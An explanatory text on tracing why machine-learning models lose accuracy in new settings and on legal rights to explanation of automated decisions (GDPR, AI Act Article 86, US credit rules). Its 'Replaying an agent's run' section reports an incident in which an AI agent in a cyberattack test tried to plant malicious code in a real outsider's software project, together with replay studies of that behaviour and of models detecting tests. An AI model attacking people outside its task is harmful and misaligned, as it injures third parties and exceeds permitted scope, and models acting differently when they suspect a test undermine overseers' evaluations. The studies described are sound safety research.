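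When patients are sorted by how they really arrived, one in five is an emergency, the same share as in testing. The change in accuracy therefore accounts for all 24 points of the drop, and the mix of patients for none. The Shapley average attributed 15 points to the mix because it sorted patients by a faulty record.

Neither calculation includes the software's default setting, which changed both columns of the table by raising the share of ticks and lowering the accuracy for patients who have one. An investigator who looked only at the figures might order two repairs, such as retraining the model for a hospital with more emergencies and trying to find out why emergencies had become harder to predict.

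If the extra ticks had been correct, part of the fall might have been unavoidable. Emergencies were harder to predict even in testing, so the expected figure for a hospital where 70% of stays really were emergencies would have been 76%. *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare* (2024) uses simulated data to calculate the performance of an ideal predictor that knows everything about the new population, and finds that even this performance changes with the population. A model may therefore do worse in a new place than in testing and still do as well there as any model could.

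### Separating the changes when there are many inputs

A real model may have dozens of inputs, which makes too many kinds of patient to list in a table. Researchers have developed several ways to estimate the same quantities statistically. They write P(X) for the mix of inputs and P(Y | X) for how outcomes depend on them. The change in mix in the calculation above is a change in P(X).

#### Cases that appear in only one place

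One difficulty is that some cases in use may have no counterpart in testing, so nobody knows how accurate the model used to be on them. Cai and colleagues therefore compare the two relationships only on cases that are common in both places. Let E(A, B) be the model's average error when the mix of inputs comes from A and the relationship between inputs and outcomes comes from B. With T for training, D for deployment and S for the shared cases, the rise in error has three parts:

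E(D, D) − E(T, T) = [E(S, T) − E(T, T)] + [E(S, D) − E(S, T)] + [E(D, D) − E(S, D)]

- The first bracket is large if familiar but difficult cases have become more common.
- The middle bracket is large if similar cases now have different outcomes.
- The last bracket is large if the model does badly on cases that were rare or absent in training.

Cai and colleagues find the shared cases by training a second model to predict whether a case comes from training or deployment. Cases it cannot classify get the most weight. The method needs true outcomes from the new setting, though fewer than training a new model would. It also depends on how one defines "shared", though Cai and colleagues say that in practice the choice made little difference to their conclusions. For the readmission example, their definition attributes 15.7 points to the changed mix and 8.3 to the changed accuracy, close to the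 Shapley average.

The researchers tested the method on census data, with models that predict whether a person has a job. One model, trained on data from West Virginia, was 70% accurate there but 61% accurate in Maryland. The method attributed much of the drop to a changed relationship between inputs and outcomes. The researchers had deliberately left out education, which affects employment and is higher in Maryland. When they added it, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

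Two other models learned from data with too many young people. The first model's data contained only people up to the age of 25. Most of its drop in performance came from unfamiliar cases, and collecting data on all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. The second model's data included older people, but too few of them. More of its drop came from familiar cases that had become more common, and giving the existing older cases more weight was enough to raise accuracy from 69% to 80%. Cai and colleagues had created these problems themselves, so the experiments show that the method can recognise a known problem but are weaker evidence that it would find an unknown one.

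The same method can also show why a remedy fails. A technique called DANN trains an image classifier to use features that look alike in old and new pictures. On satellite photographs, the classifier lost less from changed features, as intended, but the features it used had a less stable relationship with the right answers. Overall, it did no better than an ordinary classifier on new photographs.

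#### Which inputs matter

A hospital may know that the mix has changed without knowing which records to examine. In *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024) first divide the fall in performance among three broad kinds of change: a change in demographics, a change in the other inputs among people with the same demographics, and a change in outcomes among people with the same inputs. They then divide it among individual inputs.

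For the second stage, they imagine that only some of the inputs have changed and calculate how well this would reproduce the changes in performance across different kinds of patients:

importance = 1 − (average squared gap between reproduced and actual change) / (average squared actual change)

A value of 1 means the chosen inputs account for the whole pattern. Shapley values then divide the credit among individual inputs. The researchers compared their method with simpler ones in a simulation where a change in one input caused a change in a second. Only their method ranked the first input above the second.

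In one real case, a hospital model trained on general patients predicted readmission within 30 days. It was 70% accurate on general patients and 53% accurate on patients with heart failure. Most of the drop came from differences in the inputs. Almost every input had a significantly different average in the two groups, so comparing averages did little to show which inputs mattered. The method singled out two diagnoses, one for conditions caused by drugs or toxins and one for mental and substance use disorders in remission. Clinicians at the hospital found this plausible because more than 80% of its heart failure patients reported current or past substance use.

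A second model predicted who had public health insurance. It was 84% accurate in Nebraska, where its training data came from, and 66% accurate in Louisiana. This time accuracy fell mainly because the relationship between inputs and outcomes was different in Louisiana, particularly for income. Feng and colleagues suggest that the same income may mean something different in the two states because the cost of living differs.

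Their method does not require a diagram of what causes what, but it does require true outcomes from both places, enough overlap between the two groups, and a guess about how a change in one input would affect the others. It reports confidence intervals, which for the heart failure patients were too wide to show which of the two diagnoses mattered more. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that a diagnosis may be more common in one group because the patients differ or because staff document it differently. Retraining may be appropriate if the patients differ, but a difference in documentation may call for a change in how staff work. In the readmission example, their method could draw attention to the emergency tick, but someone would still have to find out why it was there.

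#### What a causal diagram adds

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, argue that performance figures alone cannot settle what changed. Suppose a model estimates Y as φ times X. In one world Y causes X, and the average of Y rises from μ₁ to μ₂. In another X causes Y, and the average of X rises by the same amount. In both worlds the model's average squared error changes by

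(1 − φ)² (μ₂² − μ₁²)

The error is the same in both worlds, but the change should be attributed to the source of Y in one and the source of X in the other. Attributing it correctly therefore requires knowledge of what causes what.

Their method starts with a diagram in which arrows lead from causes to effects. Each variable has a mechanism, which describes how it depends on its direct causes. The researchers work out how the model would perform if only some of the mechanisms had changed, then use Shapley values to divide the total change in performance among them. A mechanism that has not changed gets zero, and one whose change reduced the error gets credit for that.

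Zhang and colleagues tried their method on a model that predicts deaths in intensive care, trained on four hospitals in the American Midwest and tested on four in the South. To imitate a hospital with little data of its own, they used only 250 Southern patients. The error rose by 0.0366 on the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and what happened. The method attributed 0.0108 of this increase, or 29.5%, to the patients' ages. The researchers had removed many older patients from the Midwestern data to create a difference in age, so they knew that the method should identify it. When they added older patients to the training data, the performance gap between the two regions shrank by 36.6%. This worked better than retraining on the combined data.

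In another test, on tissue images from five hospitals, the method attributed most of the drop in tumour-detection performance to differences in the images themselves and little to a change in the link between image and diagnosis.

The assumptions are demanding. The diagram must be correct, the data must include every variable in it, and the mechanisms must be able to change independently of one another. Any combination of values that occurs in the new place must have been possible in the old one. Zhang and colleagues add that their estimates vary somewhat from sample to sample.

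In the readmission example, this approach gives the right answer if the diagram shows the real type of arrival causing the tick. The only mechanism that has changed is then how the tick depends on the arrival, and it would get all 24 points. But the hospital's data may not include the real type of arrival, which would explain why the false ticks went unnoticed. Also, staff ticked the box only for real emergencies during testing, so the test data include no planned patients with a tick. The method cannot add such patients, because it only changes how much weight existing cases get.

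### Changing the suspected cause

A technician can create the missing cases by editing copies of old records. In the test data, 80 patients in 100 had planned stays. If the software caused the drop in accuracy, adding a false tick to 50 of them at random and running the formula again should lower accuracy from 86% to about 62%. Leest and colleagues propose a general version of this test. They reproduce the suspected changes on older data with known outcomes, treating changes in the population separately from faults in the data. In their experiments on real datasets with simulated faults, this separation generally gave better estimates of both current performance and how much a repair would improve it.

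One can also test the explanation in reverse by correcting the false ticks at the new hospital and recalculating the scores. If accuracy returns to 86%, the false ticks were enough to account for the fall. If it rises only to 75%, something else is wrong as well. Correcting the record changes only the tick, so a difference in the patients' health could not produce the improvement.

Recalculating old scores can mislead, because staff may have acted on the original scores and so changed the outcomes. A more reliable test would be to switch off the default on randomly chosen wards and compare them with the others over the following months.

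Retraining the model is a common response to a fall in performance, but it is a poor test of the cause. A model retrained on the new hospital's records would probably give the tick less weight and predict better, whether the ticks were false or emergency patients at this hospital had become less likely to return. Adding an input calls for the same caution. Education may help to predict employment anywhere, so higher accuracy in Maryland does not by itself prove that the missing input caused the fall. The stronger evidence in the experiment by Cai and colleagues is that the new model did well in both states.

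Sometimes the suspected cause lies partly in the model. If several models perform equally well in testing but only some fail at the new hospital, the training procedure was underspecified, and one should compare the models as well as the data.

### Replaying an agent's run

With a language-model agent, investigators may need to explain unexpected behaviour in a single long run rather than a fall in average accuracy. They can still change one factor and run the situation again, as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, did after one of its tests went wrong in July 2026.

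AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test of how well AI agents could carry out cyberattacks, in which the agents had access to the open internet and some safety filters were off. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was supposed to attack a simulated network. After failing, it tried to get malicious code into a real software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

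In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as part of the simulation. A simple explanation is that it attacked a real person because it mistook them for a fictional one. If so, better information should have made it stop. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the run.

On long tasks, software periodically replaces an agent's earlier work with a summary. The investigators took the summary from just before the attack and made up to 16 edits, each adding information that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person or that the agent was on the real internet. They then let Mythos 5 continue while another program made up the responses, so nothing reached the internet. In separate runs, they asked the model directly whether an attack would do harm and whether it was within the scope of the test.

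After about four edits, most of the model's answers described the attack as harmful and out of scope. But even with all 16 edits, it still attacked in every run the investigators observed. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Information that changed the model's answers did not change how often it attacked, but an instruction usually did. This counts against the simple explanation. A mistaken belief about the maintainer may have contributed to the original run, but correcting it was not enough to prevent the attack.

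Järviniemi and colleagues suspect "motivated reasoning", meaning that the conclusion that would let the task continue shaped the models' arguments for it. They identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers about the maintainer, and all of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used such arguments more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability does not explain them. They think that training may have favoured completing tasks, but they had little information about the training and describe their evidence as indirect.

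They also kept the situation the same and changed the model. Six of the seven models, all except Anthropic's Opus 5.5, frequently attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they described an attack as harmful. Anthropic ran its own replay, and Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs from one point in the transcript, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. The situation alone therefore does not explain the attack, but we cannot tell from these comparisons which difference was responsible, because the models differ in many ways.

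#### When a model suspects a test

To find out whether the incident was a fluke, Järviniemi and colleagues wrote 100 simulated scenarios with similar temptations. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The rate was 8% or lower for the six other models, including 0.3% for the newer Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5.

These rates may not carry over to real use, because the models' reasoning often included discussion of whether the situation was real. The test would overstate the danger if a model attacked more because it treated its target as simulated, and understate it if a model behaved better because it detected a test of its conduct.

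GPT-6 Astra illustrates the first problem. In 89% of its runs, its reasoning included a statement that the results it was receiving were fabricated, so the investigators left the model out of their conclusions about the replay. Its attacks still went beyond its instructions, but how often it would attack real people remains uncertain.

The newer Anthropic models illustrate the second. Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned that its conduct might be under test in only 2% of runs, while later models' reasoning did so much more often and those models attacked much less. The later models may be better behaved or better at recognising tests, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute the improvement to better behaviour. A hospital technician who runs the readmission formula on an edited record does not face this problem, because the formula has no input that could reveal a test.

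The models' written reasoning is imperfect evidence, because a model may suspect a test without writing so. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad conduct as important evidence even when a model has written that its surroundings are simulated, partly because some models also write this in real use. Good conduct by a model that suspects a test is harder to interpret. The investigators are trying to make their simulations more realistic to compare such models more directly.

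## What the law requires to be explained to the person affected

Patients usually can't edit a copy of their record and run the model again, as a technician can, so they depend on what the hospital chooses to disclose or must disclose. The law sets a minimum level of disclosure for some decisions, but the rules differ on whether an organisation must explain the output, the model's general behaviour, its training or the use of the person's data.

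### The Dun & Bradstreet judgment

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer known in court as CK. The company Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her credit automatically and found it insufficient. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people subject to such decisions can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". Dun & Bradstreet sent CK a score and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. It argued that trade secrecy protected the rest, but an Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the company had not explained enough.

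The company provided nothing further, and the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling. CK went to another court, which appointed an expert to work out what Dun & Bradstreet should disclose. The expert's list included CK's data, the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. So that she could check this information, the expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The information CK had received suggested very good credit, while the assessment behind the refusal had found the opposite, which gave grounds for suspicion.

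The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what the GDPR requires. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to obtain a specific result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and must let her understand which of her data the company used. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must be able to understand how the company used them.

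The GDPR gives people the right to contest an automated decision, and the CJEU held that they cannot do so effectively without understanding the reasons for it. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would give CK that understanding. The CJEU suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, as a counterfactual explanation does.

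The object of this explanation is close to the one in the single-input reading of the joint-object thesis, which is the fact that a certain procedure gave a certain result for one person's data. A general account of how the company scores people would not be enough. If the actual assessment differed from the one CK received, Dun & Bradstreet must also explain the difference. The Vienna court had asked whether people must be told where a model's parameters come from, but the CJEU did not mention this in its answer, so the judgment contains no express duty to explain training.

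If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. CK might never see the formula, but an independent body could compare it with the explanation she receives. Austrian law had generally denied access where it would reveal a trade secret, and the CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket rule.

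The CJEU treated the accuracy of the data as a separate matter. Another part of the same GDPR article gives people access to their data so that they can check it and ask for errors to be corrected.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions that people make on the basis of a model's output. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, the person affected can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The organisation that uses the system must provide these explanations.

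Article 86 applies only if the system is listed as high-risk in the Act's Annex III, which covers areas such as employment, education and access to essential services. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right. An opinion piece published by AlgoSoc before the Act's adoption therefore questioned how much the article adds to the GDPR, but argued that it could still be useful.

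Article 86 requires an explanation of the decision, including the model's part in it. The article does not mention training or the person's data, and it is unclear whether the "main elements" of a decision include the data entries that produced a score. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that they should. It wants organisations to disclose the specific data they used and how these led to the outcome, so that people can detect errors and complain to a regulator. BEUC bases this reading on the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment, which uses similar terms but interprets a different law. BEUC itself asks for official guidelines to settle the matter.

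It is also uncertain when people can start using Article 86. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed parts of the AI Act. The amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113* does not list Article 86 among the postponed parts, so the article applies from the general starting date of 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying Annex III systems as high-risk do not start until 2 December 2027, so it is doubtful whether anyone can rely on Article 86 before then.

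If a high-risk system was already in use before the new date, the Act generally applies only once somebody significantly changes its design. Organisations that provide or use systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rules, Regulation B, require lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials* (2023) explains that a lender must give the specific, principal reasons, which must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The object of explanation is a single refusal and the factors behind it, so a lender can meet this duty without describing the whole model or its training.

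The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a circular on credit decisions based on complex algorithms in 2022. A second circular, in 2023, added that lenders using such models often cannot rely on the checklist of reasons in the CFPB's sample forms. The CFPB withdrew the first circular on 12 May 2025 (*Withdrawn Guidance*), and PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* lists the second among the documents withdrawn. The CFPB (2025) described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final", but said that it should not enforce or rely on the guidance during its review.

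A year later the CFPB returned to a similar position, according to the trade publication National Mortgage Professional. Its article *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* reports that Circular 2026-03, issued on 5 May 2026, holds lenders that use machine learning fully responsible for giving specific and accurate reasons.

The duty comes from the Act and Regulation B, so withdrawing the guidance did not remove it. The CFPB amended Regulation B in April 2026, but the changes listed in Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* concern discrimination, the discouragement of applicants and special credit programmes.

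### What people are owed

Philosophers disagree about what explanation an organisation owes the people it makes decisions about. It could be an explanation of their own case, of the rule applied to them, or of why that rule was adopted.

The best argument for explaining a person's own case is that it gives them some control over their life. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, considers explanations that identify what made a difference to a decision. An applicant refused a mortgage can learn what to change before applying again. Someone refused health insurance because of an existing illness can look for another insurer or vote for a different health system, even though they can't change the illness. Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, recounts a related argument by Venkatasubramanian and Alfaro that people need to make long-term plans, and can't if an opaque bureaucracy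 can impose setbacks they can't reverse.

This argument fits Robbins's view that results, rather than processes, need explaining. Pamuk objects that people who learn only what to change have to take that advice on trust, which gives the state more power over them. If a child protection system told parents they could get their child back by moving house or having mental health treatment, they would have little choice but to try, even if they could not see why it would help. The objection is weaker when the explanation helps someone find a mistake in their record, because correcting it does not require them to live differently or defer to the model.

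Explaining the rule has a different advantage, which is that it helps people check whether an organisation treated others by the same standard. They cannot tell this from their own case. In Taylor's example, it would be unfair to require a higher salary from one applicant than from another for the same credit, all else being equal, but an applicant who knew only their own salary requirement could not discover the difference. Taylor also reports Seth Lazar's argument that automated decisions are a form of political power. The people who authorise that power should be able to find out whether officials are using it legitimately.

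Pamuk replies that disclosing how models work mostly empowers experts, many of them from private companies, because the public cannot understand the technical details. This is a serious problem for a model with millions of parameters, but not for the readmission formula.

A public rule that applies to everyone can still be a bad one. In 2020, many UK school students received automatically calculated grades instead of taking final exams. The calculations used each school's expected performance, which lowered the grades of students from underperforming schools. A student who knew this would understand the rule and their own grade, but could still ask why their school's results should count against them.

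Pamuk argues that governments owe the public an explanation, in terms that ordinary people can understand, of why a system distributes benefits and burdens as it does. The explanation should also appeal to standards that people have settled politically, so that the public can challenge the system and hold those responsible to account. A list of what someone should change leaves the rule unquestioned and suggests that the problem lies with the individual. Pamuk's argument is the strongest one for explaining why a rule was adopted, but it concerns government power and would need further support to cover a private lender.

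Taylor doubts that any of this establishes a right to explanation. The case for such a right must show that the benefit of explanations justifies the burden of providing them, and it may be impossible to get the reasons people want from an opaque system. Taylor therefore recommends evaluating automated systems by their outcomes. But a system with good outcomes overall can still make a mistake about one person. And the reasons for adopting a rule must come from the people who adopted it, who can give them even if the model is opaque.

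The legal provisions above mostly concern the person's own case. The *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment also requires some explanation of the rule, to the extent that the organisation applied it to that person. None of the three expressly requires an organisation to justify adopting the rule.

### The patient who scores 19

Suppose a recovery service accepts patients who score 15 or less, and its software automatically refuses a patient who scores 19. With a correct record, the patient would have scored 9 and got a place. The GDPR right could apply to this refusal. Article 86 could apply if a nurse instead made the decision based on the score and the system counted as high-risk. The US duty covers only credit, so the comparable case would be a patient applying for a loan.

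| Answer to the patient | GDPR explanation | Article 86 | US duty | Reveals the false tick? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The formula is 5 + 2a + 10e." | No | No | No | No |
| "A computer model rated your risk as too high, so we refused you." | No | Possibly | Probably not | No |
| "The main reason was your emergency admission." | Probably not | Probably not | Probably | Yes |
| "Our model gave you 19 because your record shows two earlier admissions and an emergency. The limit is 15. With a planned stay you would have scored 9 and got a place." | Probably | Probably | Probably | Yes |

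The formula fails here, even though it is simple and the CJEU objected to complex ones, because the letters do not tell the patient which data the hospital used. The second answer describes the model's role and may cover the main elements of the decision, depending on how courts read Article 86. It would fail on BEUC's reading because it leaves out the data.

The third answer correctly reports that the formula scored an emergency, but the emergency never happened. A lender that gave a reason based on a similar error would still accurately describe a factor it had considered, so the organisation could meet its duty without noticing the mistake. The patient would notice, since people usually know whether they arrived for a planned stay, but they would be much less likely to recognise a false blood test result.

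The way the organisation selects its principal reasons could also hide the tick, for instance if the organisation compared the patient only with others who had a tick.

Even an explanation that follows the CJEU's suggestion could mislead. Suppose the hospital says that it used the type of stay and that a different type would have led to acceptance, but does not say which type is on the patient's record. A patient who came in for a planned stay might conclude that the service prefers emergencies.

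The GDPR's separate right of access would give the patient a copy of the record, which would show the tick. But the copy might contain hundreds of entries with no sign of which ones mattered, so the patient is most likely to find the error by asking for both the data and the explanation.

If a nurse corrects the box after the refusal and the hospital then sends the patient a score of 9, the patient is in much the same position as CK, with a good score and an unexplained refusal. Under the judgment, the hospital would have to explain the 19 it actually used, which it can do only if it kept a record of the run.

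Explaining the rule or the reasons for adopting it would not reveal this patient's false tick. The hospital could truthfully say that emergency patients had returned more often in the past. However, having to defend a rule that gives one box 10 points might lead somebody to check how reliable the box is. An audit of outcomes could also reveal a problem, since the model had become less accurate for patients with a tick. Either check could uncover the software's default setting and so all the other false ticks, while the answers in the table would at best help to correct one.
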